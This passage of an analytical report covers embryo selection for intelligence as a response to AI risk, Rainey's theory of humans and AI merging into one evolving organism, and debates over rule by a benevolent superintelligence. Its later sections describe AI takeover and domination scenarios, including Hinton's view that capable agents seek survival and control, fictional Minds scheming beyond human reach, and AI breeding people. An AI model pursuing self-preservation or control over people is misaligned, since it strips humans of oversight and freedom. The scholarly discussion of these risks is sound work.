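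Scores have improved since. But a score can do well among strangers by picking up signs of a prosperous family, which doesn't help in choosing between two embryos with the same parents, so *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that companies need to test their scores on siblings. The best sibling validation by 2026 used 4,642 pairs from UK Biobank, a British research database, and 736 pairs from an American study of children. After correction for the noise in short intelligence tests, one standard deviation on the score corresponded to about 0.45 standard deviations of ability, or 6.7 IQ points. Siblings' scores vary less than strangers' by a factor of √2, so one standard deviation among embryos corresponds to about 4.7 points. That is 63 per cent of the 7.5 points that a perfect predictor would capture.

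| Embryos | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain at 2019 accuracy (0.29) | Gain at 2026 accuracy (0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.0 | 15.3 |

The gain has more than doubled in seven years, although the company behind the new score sells it and has kept the full method secret. The critique *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* had set a lower limit, calculating that even the best possible score of this type would gain about 6 points from ten embryos. Without the correction for noisy tests, the new score gains 5.8 points, so the disagreement is mostly about that correction. The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability, not the result of one short test. But the same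 critique notes that when a person retakes an IQ test after a month, the result typically differs from the first by 8 points, which is more than the whole gain.

Parents will usually get less than the table suggests. A typical cycle yields about half a dozen eggs at best, according to EPPC's *Preimplantation Genetic Testing and In Vitro Gametogenesis* (2025), and the top embryo may fail to implant or end in a miscarriage. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models these losses for two groups of real patients. With a 2016 score, the expected gain was about 3 points before these losses, but only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other after them. Luck also matters a great deal after birth. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, which discusses the lab's 2019 study, reports that in large families the child with the top score for height grew up to be tallest only a quarter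 of the time, and height is easier to predict than IQ.

Small average gains have a larger effect at the extremes. If the average rises by 7.3 points, the share of children above an IQ of 145 goes from about 1.3 in a thousand to 6 in a thousand. This is the best argument for including ordinary selection in the plan, but it isn't very strong, because the world already has roughly ten million people at that level, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a kind of researcher who does not yet exist.

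### Repeated selection and gene editing

Shulman and Bostrom saw that repeated selection was the way past this limit. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Each cycle would take six months or less, and no child would be born until after the final cycle.

At 7.3 points a round, gaining the 105 points between an average person and Benson-Tilsen's target would take 14 or 15 rounds, or about seven years in the laboratory. That is surely too optimistic, because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on, and nobody knows whether a score derived from ordinary people still works on genomes unlike anyone's. Gwern roughly guesses that the cost is between $1 million and $100 million. Shulman and Bostrom suggest spreading this cost over many children, but those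 children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them and more closely related to one another. The laboratory would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

Benson-Tilsen's own estimate falls well short of his goal, a gain of 105 IQ points. He thinks new methods could raise an embryo's score by ten standard deviations. Because the score he uses is one-third accurate, he estimates a gain in actual ability of 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. A child of average parents would then have an IQ of 150, an enormous change for a family, but on a normal curve more than three million living people score at least that high. The better score available in 2026 would raise the gain to about 67 points. Reaching 105 would take exceptional donors, stronger selection or a better predictor.

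The harder obstacle is growing a healthy child from such a cell. Chemical marks on DNA help determine which genes are active, and natural eggs and sperm carry the pattern an embryo needs. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give a laboratory-made human cell this pattern, and Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm. That birth would show that one round can work, but would fall far short of showing that a dozen can.

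Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly instead of selecting among embryos, usually with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Polygenic scores can include variants that predict intelligence only because they sit close on the chromosome to the ones that affect it. Selection still works in that case, since a child usually inherits both, but editing a variant that doesn't affect intelligence achieves nothing. Each correct edit would also add very little, so a large gain would need a great many edits, and every cut risks damage elsewhere. Gwern judged that editing could not yet make more than a few changes per embryo. The start-up Preventive has the narrower aim of finding out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*.

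### What the law allows

American parents may screen embryos for almost anything. Snead (2024), in *What It Means to Be Human*, describes the practice, including tests for probable low IQ, as legal and "essentially unregulated" beyond the general rules on medicine and human tissue. The Pulitzer Center reports that this freedom draws fertility patients to the United States from around the world. In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for conditions that a regulator has approved. Doctors' organisations are wary even where screening is legal. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* cites several professional societies that have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for clinics.

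Heritable editing faces much tighter limits. Since late 2015, a clause in US spending law has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a deliberately edited embryo. Dozens of countries, including Britain, forbid such pregnancies outright. The law therefore permits embryo selection, which gains a few IQ points, but blocks editing, which might gain many. Even selection is unpopular, with surveys finding between 13 and 28 per cent approval for choosing embryos by intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that IVF was about as unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose dramatically.

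### Whether there is time

If a couple selects an embryo this month, the child will be born in 2027, turn 21 in 2048 and perhaps finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. The selection will have added about six IQ points. Repeated embryo selection might add enough to matter, but the first children from it are very unlikely to be born before the mid-2030s. They would start their careers around 2060.

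Few forecasts about AI leave that much time. Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel revised that forecast, largely because of AI's rapid advance in mathematics, and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil expects it to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, when a child born in 2027 will be thirteen. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's survey spent years on this kind of research, then left it for alignment after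 concluding that there isn't time for even one generation. A more hopeful reply there guesses "0-2 or 0-3 generations".

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They write that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it cannot run alongside AI development, which would have to be halted first, for years or decades. Benson-Tilsen adds that a delay is only useful if people have some way out at the end of it, which he thinks smarter people would provide. So the argument about timelines doesn't refute the plan, but it does show how long the halt would have to last. Sustaining it would mean solving one of the hardest problems that AI poses, because governments would have to keep it in force until at least the 2050s, through many elections and changes of regime, while computers presumably kept getting cheaper.

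A shorter halt would favour methods for adults. Raising the intelligence of someone who already works on alignment by two standard deviations could help within a few years, whereas an enhanced embryo would first have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen prefers embryos because the possible gains are larger, but he expects that humanity has some decades. Someone who expects five or ten years should probably prefer adult methods, though nobody yet has a safe way to deliver the gene edits to an adult brain.

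### Wisdom, inequality and the children themselves

Making more people very clever might simply speed up the race to superintelligence, since clever people are not always wise and very clever people started the race. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the smartest humans share the basic kindness of everyone else, and that modest enhancement should not change this. But Benson-Tilsen wants people further above Einstein than Einstein was above most of his colleagues, which may not count as modest. Yudkowsky and Soares also take the risk of a power grab seriously, and would manage it by enhancing people slowly, placing them in well-designed institutions and starting with people who are "visibly altruistic and charitable". That last safeguard makes sense for adults, but it wouldn't work for embryos because nobody can observe their character.

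Enhancement could also worsen inequality, a prospect that one reader of the survey described as terrifying. If only the rich can afford smarter children, their advantage will become partly biological. Gwern expected that if only current IVF patients could choose among hundreds of embryos for intelligence, their children would dominate the next generation's elite. Defenders can say that everyone would benefit if a few hundred gifted people made AI safe. They can also call for public funding, and the Berkeley Genomics Project lists "accessible" among its aims. But Carmi Lab notes that the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, so even a free service would give some families much less than others.

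Parents would come under pressure too. The legal scholar Sonia Suter, whom BioEdge quotes, fears that choosing among very many embryos would shift the goal of selection from preventing harm to "perfecting" reproduction. Parents who declined might then seem negligent. Their position would resemble that of the office worker whose colleagues all have implants, except that they would be choosing for their child. Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with IVF also supports this worry, because a practice becomes harder to refuse as it becomes normal, and that can happen quickly.

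Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes the harshest criticism, a charge of eugenics. It also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to tell readers of their book that they want superintelligence in the end, and quotes a MIRI report that favours building it "only once we know how to do so safely". This second charge is weak, because they say much the same on their own website, If Anyone Builds It, where *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* describes the choice as one between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly. The eugenics charge is stronger. Parents who freely choose an embryo are not under the state coercion that twentieth-century eugenicists relied on. But Yudkowsky and Soares also write of "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", and somebody would have to commission such a team.

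Benson-Tilsen admits that the baby cannot consent, but answers that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity. That would make for a better life, but it does not settle what the life is for. No child consents to its genes, and a gifted eighteen-year-old who would rather play the violin than study alignment is not an instrument so long as nobody stops them. But a programme created to save humanity could not easily let many of its children choose other work. Its managers would have a strong reason to steer the children from birth and to make leaving hard, much the same reason a dominant AI might have for breeding people to suit its purposes.

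## The theory that humans and AI could become one evolving organism

Merging with AI and embryo selection would each happen only if people chose it. Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, thinks humans and AI could also become parts of a single evolving organism without anyone intending it. Phoenix predicted a "major transition" of this kind in his TED talk, and Rainey has tried to work out what such a transition would require.

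Rainey has grown more cautious about whether humans and AI will become one evolving organism. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he called this transition "imminently realizable". Three years later, the Max Planck Society stressed in *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) that his new paper only sets out the conditions for the transition and does not predict it.

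### What natural selection needs

Natural selection acts on any population whose members reproduce and pass on differences that affect how many offspring they leave. The members can be single animals or, in some cases, groups of animals. Honeybee colonies differ from one another and produce new colonies, which resemble the old ones because each colony descends from a single queen. Selection can therefore favour one colony over another, much as it favours one bee over another. Rainey compares these nested levels to a set of Russian dolls, in which colonies contain bees, bees contain cells, and cells contain parts that once lived independently.

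His main precedent is the complex cell. Animals, plants and fungi are made of complex cells, which keep most of their genes in a nucleus and usually get most of their energy from small bodies called mitochondria. The first complex cell arose when two simpler microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined. One engulfed or invaded the other, and from then on the two reproduced together. Selection began to act on the pair, which made it a composite individual, and a change that helped the pair could spread even if one partner lost its independence as a result.

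Biologists who try to explain how groups become individuals face a circular problem. Natural selection could make groups good at reproducing, but it can't act on groups until they reproduce. Rainey proposes that the environment can supply the missing conditions at first, which he and his colleagues call ecological scaffolding.

He illustrates it with bacteria in a pond. The water is short of oxygen, so cells do best at the surface, but they can only stay there by clinging to a reed. A single cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat, which eventually grows too heavy, collapses and dies. A cell drifting from another mat then colonises the empty reed, and the new mat resembles the one that cell came from. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate. Although the bacteria have no capacity to form a larger organism, their mats vary, reproduce and inherit traits, so selection acts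 on mats as well as on cells.

### An experiment with red and green bacteria

Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell imposed conditions like these in the laboratory, and Rainey reports the results. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in a fluorescent protein, which made one strain green and the other red. They put equal numbers of each, a mixture that looks yellow, into 60 wells of a plastic plate. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities, and the other 30 left no descendants. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and used them to start 60 new communities in a fresh plate.

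They repeated this for 35 cycles, or 70 days. In one version they chose the 30 communities at random, and the faster-growing green strain took over every well. In the other they chose the communities closest to yellow, and mixed communities survived to the end.

A sample of 100 cells from an even mixture typically misses a 50:50 split by about five cells, so some new communities started with extra red cells by chance. The extra red cells offset the faster growth of the green ones, so those wells stayed closer to yellow and the experimenters kept them. Selection among communities thus held back the green strain, which would have outgrown the red one if only individual cells had competed.

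The experimenters had to keep choosing, however. The result does not show that the red and green cells had begun to cooperate, or that the mixture would have lasted once the choosing stopped. Rainey expects that with continued selection the cells would evolve ways of keeping the balance themselves. For example, a mutant red cell that attached itself to green cells would leave more communities with the right mixture, and those communities would spread. He cites computer models in which such interactions evolved and the balance then held without outside selection.

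Later modelling shows that this doesn't always happen. In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) simulated cells that either multiply where they are or leave to found a new group. When each cell had a fixed tendency to leave, that tendency evolved to suit the imposed conditions and evolved back once those conditions ended. The change could last only when cells responded to how many others were around them.

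Doulcier and colleagues found that a group trait can outlast the rules that produced it only if both the old and new ways of life are stable under ordinary conditions, so that a population stays in whichever it has reached. The imposed rules must make the old way unstable and last until the population has changed enough for evolution to carry it toward the new way without them. If a law ever required people to live in partnership with an AI, these conditions would help determine whether repealing the law restored the earlier way of life.

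### Three ways it could happen with AI

People made AI, whereas the archaeon and the bacterium started out as separate forms of life. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces the component that it later joins with. He argues that such a component is easy to overlook because it looks like a mere product or tool.

His clearest evidence that a lineage can produce a separate evolving population comes from contagious cancers. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, certain cancers now spread from one animal to another, accumulating mutations and undergoing selection as they go. Each began as part of an animal and became a parasite on others like it. A transition would instead require the new component to become part of how its makers reproduce.

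Rainey describes three ways AI might reach that point. The first involves AI systems that last a long time without reproducing. Today's large language models broadly fit this description, since developers retrain them and carry improvements into the next version. In a 2025 paper, Rainey and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier imagine such a system embedded across the world, learning from people and shaping them in turn (the paper's opening is reproduced in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner, career opportunities and access to education.

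A lasting AI could change which people have the most children, but it would not reproduce jointly with them, so Rainey places this case largely outside true individuality. He allows one borderline case, in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI. If the AI set that condition itself, it would in effect be breeding people.

In the second case, AI systems copy themselves with variations and become their own evolving lineages. Humans and AI would then resemble the two ancient microbes, which were separate at first and grew increasingly dependent on each other. Their interests could also diverge, so each side would need ways to punish or abandon a bad partner. Lo and Zhao explored a safeguard of this type by simulating competing AI lineages in which people could choose which systems to restore after a breakdown.

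Other biologists doubt that self-copying AI would become a partner. Eörs Szathmáry, who set out the theory of major transitions with John Maynard Smith in 1995, warns, with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels, about AI that evolves. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces their distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which systems to copy, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They point out that AI could inherit improvements acquired in use, without having to rely on chance mutations. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control over the reproduction of AI to be "absolute and complete", and Szathmáry fears a transition in which AI would "replace or at least dominate humans".

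Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that with developers' current methods, humans set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage, so AI is the domesticated party. That is a fair description of those methods, but it shows only that humans have this control today, and the warning is about losing it.

### An AI handed down from parent to child

Rainey thinks the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition is the third case, in which children inherit an AI from their parents. It requires no change to anyone's genes. In his 2023 version, the law requires everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their own devices onto a new one for each child.

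Suppose a couple have used their AI assistants for twenty years. The assistants have learned what each partner responds to and have influenced what they read, whom they met, how they looked after their health and what they bought. When their daughter is born, the couple copy what the assistants have learned to hers. She inherits her parents' genes biologically and their AI legally. Other families' assistants have learned different habits, so the pairs of person and AI vary. If some pairs have more children than others, and the children inherit both parts, selection acts on the pairs.

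Selection of this kind favors whatever leaves more descendants. An assistant that steered its user toward early marriage and a large family would spread, whether or not this made the user happier. People who tended to follow such an assistant's advice would also have more children than people who ignored it. After enough generations, people and assistants might become so well adapted to each other that neither could easily manage alone, and the law would no longer be necessary. Rainey notes that the dependence starts out one-sided, because the AI already depends completely on the human.

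He also considers who should pass on the AI. Mitochondria usually come from the mother alone, and he thinks inheritance from both parents would cause conflicts that harm the offspring, so he expects an AI copied from one parent to form the stronger bond. He worries more that governments, religious groups, or anyone else able to alter the AI's contents during copying could steer each new generation toward their own goals.

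Rainey accepts that much the same argument applies, up to a point, to a hammer, which parents also hand down and which also affects how well people live. But a hammer can't learn its owner's habits and respond to them within seconds, so a hammer and its owner can't adapt to each other nearly as quickly as an AI and its user can.

### Firms that have offspring

Rainey's 2026 paper adds a case that doesn't depend on human births. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. The companies that replace a bankrupt one need not resemble its successful rivals. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if a company's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions were all stored in a system that someone could copy.

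A delivery company might use an AI to set routes, train staff and decide whom to promote. Its owners could then copy the system to another city, where it would recruit new people and run the branch in the same way. If that branch did well, its managers might copy the system again, perhaps with changes. The result would be a family tree of companies in which the new ones resemble the old. Competition would favour the lines that multiply most reliably, and *Autogenic transitions in individuality* concludes that such companies would therefore probably select, train or keep staff according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

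Franchises already do some of this. A restaurant chain copies its manual, menu and layout in each new town, although people don't call the chain an organism. But a manual leaves a lot to the manager's judgement, and branches develop local habits. An AI that made the decisions would preserve much more of what made the first branch distinctive.

### The warning from the mitochondrion

The two microbes that formed the complex cell took on unequal roles. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, has lost most of its own genes and works under the control of the nucleus. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes a possible future in which humans provide reproduction and energy and AI serves as the information hub, a division of labour that would give humans the role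 of the mitochondrion.

In the 2026 paper, Rainey warns explicitly that nothing in evolutionary theory gives the lineage that started a transition the leading role in what results. Once selection acts on the whole, control tends to go to whichever part is best placed to coordinate it, and Rainey thinks that part could well be the AI. The fact that people built the AI "would confer no protection".

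Hochberg is less alarmed by the prospect. He says such a transition would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many earlier ones the parts lost their autonomy but more complex and stable forms emerged. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) presents the pair's position as somewhat more guarded. They think it is hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, and they want people to steer it to preserve human agency.

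Hochberg is right about the stability, but it belongs to the combined organism as a whole. Chickens, like mitochondria, have become extremely numerous, but that doesn't mean they live well. Mitochondria presumably have no wishes for the cell to frustrate, but people do, and the combined organism could flourish for a very long time while the humans in it led lives they would never have chosen. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own. Humans that dependent on the system couldn't simply leave it, and they would be instruments even if it looked after them well.

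The comparison also weakens Butler's hope that machines would be kind to people because they needed them. A cell depends just as much on its mitochondria, but this dependence has not given them any control over it.

### How the theory stands up

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, doubts a related claim, that human societies have become individuals in their own right. *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (McShea, 2023) compares societies with complex cells, multicellular organisms and insect colonies. Rainey agrees that humans are very unlikely to come to live like bees in a hive. McShea does not discuss AI, but his four reasons are also a useful test of whether people and AI could become one organism.

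He starts with the requirement that an individual have a boundary, with closer ties among its parts than to anything outside. Human ties overlap, since the same person may belong to a family, a workplace and a tennis club. Ties between people and AI are at least as tangled. A person may use one assistant at work and another at home, and each may serve millions of other people. An AI that stayed within one family would have a clearer boundary, although the company that hosted and updated it would still connect it to other families' AIs.

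McShea's second reason is that societies mostly last and spread, and seldom produce daughter societies. Selection can favour things that last or grow, but it builds complex adaptations mainly by acting on many offspring at once. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers this the most important of the four objections, because the members of a society can become thoroughly dependent on one another without the society reproducing.

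A single worldwide AI would also fail this test, because it would have no offspring and perhaps no rivals. Its developers could still improve it quickly by studying its mistakes and retraining it. People might come to rely on it and follow its decisions within a few years, without any new organism having evolved. The objection counts against the biological theory, but it is no reason to expect people to keep control.

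The remaining two reasons concern how specialized the parts are and what they have lost. A liver cell in an animal never turns into a nerve cell, but people change jobs, and McShea notes that a fireman occasionally becomes a piano player. Parts of larger individuals also tend to lose parts of their own. Mitochondria lost genes, and some worker insects have no ovaries. Human brains have probably shrunk over the past few thousand years, but McShea finds the evidence inconclusive, and AI can hardly have caused it. He adds that a human could still survive alone in the wild, while none of our cells could, as far as anyone knows. Someone who relies on a phone may lose the ability to read a map, but their children can still learn it.

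McShea calls his judgements impressionistic and does not rule out that a transition has begun. He compares the relationship between people and AI with transitions that finished long ago. The archaeon and the bacterium would presumably have failed the same test when they first came together, so the test can show that people and AI are not one organism now, but not that they will never become one.

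The length of a human generation is a more serious problem for the inherited AI. The bacteria went through 35 cycles in 70 days. At 25 to 30 years each, 35 human generations would take about 875 to 1,050 years. If developers released just one new model a year, a child's assistant would go through 25 or more versions before the child became a parent.

This matters because selection needs something that stays the same long enough for children to inherit it. Breeders estimate the effect of selection with a simple formula:

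change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the parents exceed the population average in some trait, and heritability is the share of that advantage that shows up in their children. Suppose that people who rely heavily on AI have more children, so that the average parent scores 10 points above the population average on a scale of reliance. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation's average rises by 5 points. If each new model erased most of what the parents' assistants had learned, heritability might fall to 0.05, and the average would rise by half a point. Suppliers could preserve some of the inheritance by carrying personal records over from one model to the next, but they could also remove much of the variation by giving every family the same new model.

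Children would also pick up habits from outside the family. Drawing on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, Nejad Kourki notes that people learn from many members of their community, so a cultural trait often has no clear parent. A girl with her mother's AI would still learn from teachers, friends and the assistants her friends used.

No government requires parents to pass an AI on to their children. Some parents hand down old phones, and their subscriptions and apps often reach their children. Rainey counts this as an early form of inheriting an AI, but the children can delete it all. Without a rule that nearly everyone obeyed for many generations, little would keep each family and its AI together. Such a rule would be easy to notice, and people would have centuries to repeal it.

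Even if a composite individual did evolve, it might not think as a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, notes that many biological collectives evolve as units without thinking as units. Shi ranks the ties between people and AI on five levels. At the first, a person uses AI as a tool, and at the second, AI organises information for a person who still sets the goals. The third involves lasting routines between person and AI, and the fourth a shared history in which both can correct errors. At the fifth, they would jointly maintain and revise a common set of memories that guided the person across many parts of life. Shi describes the second level as common today and the fifth as "not established".

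To demonstrate that highest level, researchers would need to find, among other things, that a person's recollections changed the AI's records and that what the AI retrieved measurably changed what the person later remembered or inferred. A person and an AI could meet this standard without ever having joint offspring, while a family and its inherited AI could evolve together for centuries without sharing any thoughts. Advocates of merger hope for shared thinking, through which a person would gain the AI's understanding. Rainey's theory is mostly about evolving together, and it does not claim that people would gain that understanding.

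The copied firm avoids several of these objections. It could produce offspring in weeks, no law would have to compel it, and its owners would already have a reason to copy whatever made money. Its weakness as a composite individual is that only the AI is inherited, while each new branch hires its own people. Some ants similarly raid the nests of other species and carry off the young, which grow up to work for a colony that never has to breed them. Unlike captured ants, employees can resign, but resigning would help them much less if every other employer ran on a copy of the same system.

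## Whether life under a benevolent ruling AI would be acceptable

Rainey's theory describes how people could become dependent parts of a larger organism, whether or not anything in it cared about them. Guardianship sounds better because the dominant AI would look after the people it rules. Long before AI, Plato wanted philosophers to govern his ideal city, and the political scientist Robert Dahl later used "guardianship" for the claim that those who know best should govern everyone else. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that Dahl rejected this claim because he thought guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could practically have, and no group had ever shown the required competence. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, so defenders of guardianship can argue that Dahl's objection applies only to human rulers.

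### The case for a wise ruler

Nearly five million children under five die every year, most from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. An AI that cared about people and was far wiser than any government might end most of those deaths within a few years. It might also cure diseases that are now incurable and prevent wars by making them impossible to win. Anyone who would reject such an AI for the sake of self-government should be able to justify that choice to the parents of children it might have saved.

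Most people would also have little political control to lose. One vote almost never decides a national election, and governments have handed interest rates to central bankers and constitutional disputes to judges. People who live under a brutal dictator have even less influence, so under a kind AI they would lose almost no political freedom and be much safer.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's view of authority could justify such a ruler. He holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient doesn't need to understand pharmacology to take the pills a doctor prescribes, so long as the doctor's patients tend to recover. But Rost points out that Raz meant this for cases where people can judge the authority's record for themselves. People under a ruling AI could judge only part of its record. They would notice whether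 wars had stopped and children were surviving, but they couldn't tell which better options the AI had passed over, and they would have trouble checking any figures it supplied.

Another philosopher, David Estlund, objects to what he calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge gives someone the right to rule. A dietitian may know far better than a client what the client should eat, but that gives the dietitian no right to control the client's diet.

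### What Tegmark and Banks leave to people

In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark compares three ruling AIs using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs, which has food and safety at the bottom and meaning near the top. The protector god prioritizes meaning and purpose, while the benevolent dictator aims for education and fun. The zookeeper provides food, safety and just enough variety to keep people interesting to watch.

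The benevolent dictator gives people a wide choice in their private lives. It divides the world into sectors devoted to interests such as art, religion or wilderness, and people can move between them. They may not build weapons or a rival superintelligence, and the AI limits how many children they have. The limit on births brings the scenario close to domestication, although it gives the AI less control than choosing children's traits would.

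The protector god, an AI that rules in secret, probably leaves people a good deal of real control as well as the feeling of it. But they can't object to a ruler they don't know about. Secrecy also reduces welfare, because to stay hidden the AI must let some preventable suffering continue.

In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, the ruling AI leaves people almost nothing. He suggests it might keep a small breeding population as a curiosity, much as people keep pandas, because doing so would take few of its resources. He adds that zoos exist to please their visitors more than their pandas. Such an AI could therefore preserve the human species without caring much how any human felt.

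The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks gives the most attractive picture of guardianship in his Culture novels, the first of which appeared in 1987. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds of a civilisation called the Culture. Its human inhabitants live for centuries without money or compulsory work, vote on some large questions and can leave if they like. They have far more freedom than Tegmark's rulers allow, but a fan of the novels, commenting on the blog thezvi, still considers the humans pets because they cannot hold a Mind to account. In *Excession* (1996), some Minds scheme to start a war, and no human can stop them. Another Mind reads people's thoughts without their consent, and the other Minds punish it only with a rude nickname.

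Another commenter replied that anyone who imagines the Minds abusing people is no longer assuming they are benevolent, and that people give up some control of their lives all the time. Both points are fair, but people in the Culture can't ensure that the Minds stay benevolent. Banks could keep them kind by writing them that way, but nobody could do the same for a real AI.

### Hinton's mother and baby

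Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct so that a powerful AI would be kind. He proposed this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, which Rogelberg (2025) covered in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he also thinks efforts to keep such machines permanently subservient will fail. He bases his proposal on the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother.

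Hinton also argues that the instinct would last. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would normally refuse it, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. He expects that "most of" the caring AIs would likewise keep the instinct, since they wouldn't want people to die. "Most" is worrying because a single powerful AI that dropped the instinct could do enormous harm unless the others stopped it.

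Hinton repeated the proposal at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. *KI als Mutter* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that he contrasted a motherly AI with an obedient assistant, and that he thinks AI will very probably be far better than people at almost every intellectual task within a decade. According to *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026), he questioned whether developers could make the maternal instinct last in a system that can change its own code. He doesn't rely on that instinct alone, and that same month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

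A baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed by crying, but only because she already cares, and it has no say in where the family lives. If a human mother neglects her baby, relatives can step in and a court can remove the child, but nobody could take humanity away from a neglectful AI. Hinton is mainly concerned with survival, and in June 2025 he put the chance that AI would wipe people out at 10 to 20 per cent. Being mothered by an AI is clearly better than extinction, but that doesn't make it a good way to live.

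### Why a kind master is still a master

Marvin Minsky said in *Life* magazine in 1970 that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only if the computers allowed it, as pets if people were lucky. Some people like the idea. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet". In "Friendly AI will still be our master" (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from Minsky's remark and argues that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster, because people would lose their freedom.

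Sparrow takes his account of freedom from Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy. Pettit rejects the common view that people are free so long as nobody interferes with them. He asks us to imagine a horse whose rider has let the reins go slack. The horse goes where it pleases, but Pettit concludes that it isn't free, because it does so only with the rider's permission and the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

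Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could otherwise make. In his later writing, interference is arbitrary when the person subject to it doesn't control it, so even well-meant interference can be arbitrary. A father who reads his adult daughter's letters to protect her from bad company interferes arbitrarily in this sense, because he acts on his own judgement of her interests and she has no way to stop him.

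A kind master is less likely to interfere harmfully, but still has power over the servant, because the master can withdraw that kindness at will and the servant has no control over what happens then. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, cites Pettit's image of a doorkeeper. It isn't enough for every door to be open if a doorkeeper could easily close, jam or hide one. People need what Pettit calls "antipower", some power of their own over whoever governs them.

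Pettit doesn't object to all interference. A government that taxes and imprisons people doesn't necessarily dominate its citizens if they share control of it and can contest its decisions. A citizen who pays a tax she voted against can therefore be freer than a slave whose indulgent owner never gives an order.

Domination also changes how people behave. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. An employee whose boss can sack anyone on a whim learns to laugh at the boss's jokes, even if the boss has never done so. Sparrow expects people to flatter and placate a ruling AI in much the same way, and to find it hard to make plans while wondering how it will react.

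### Sparrow's argument in steps

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a direct reply to Sparrow, sets out his argument as a series of premises. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are not free if something dominates them.
3. A superintelligent AI would dominate people even if it were friendly, because it could interfere in their choices and they could not control it.
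4. Therefore people should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

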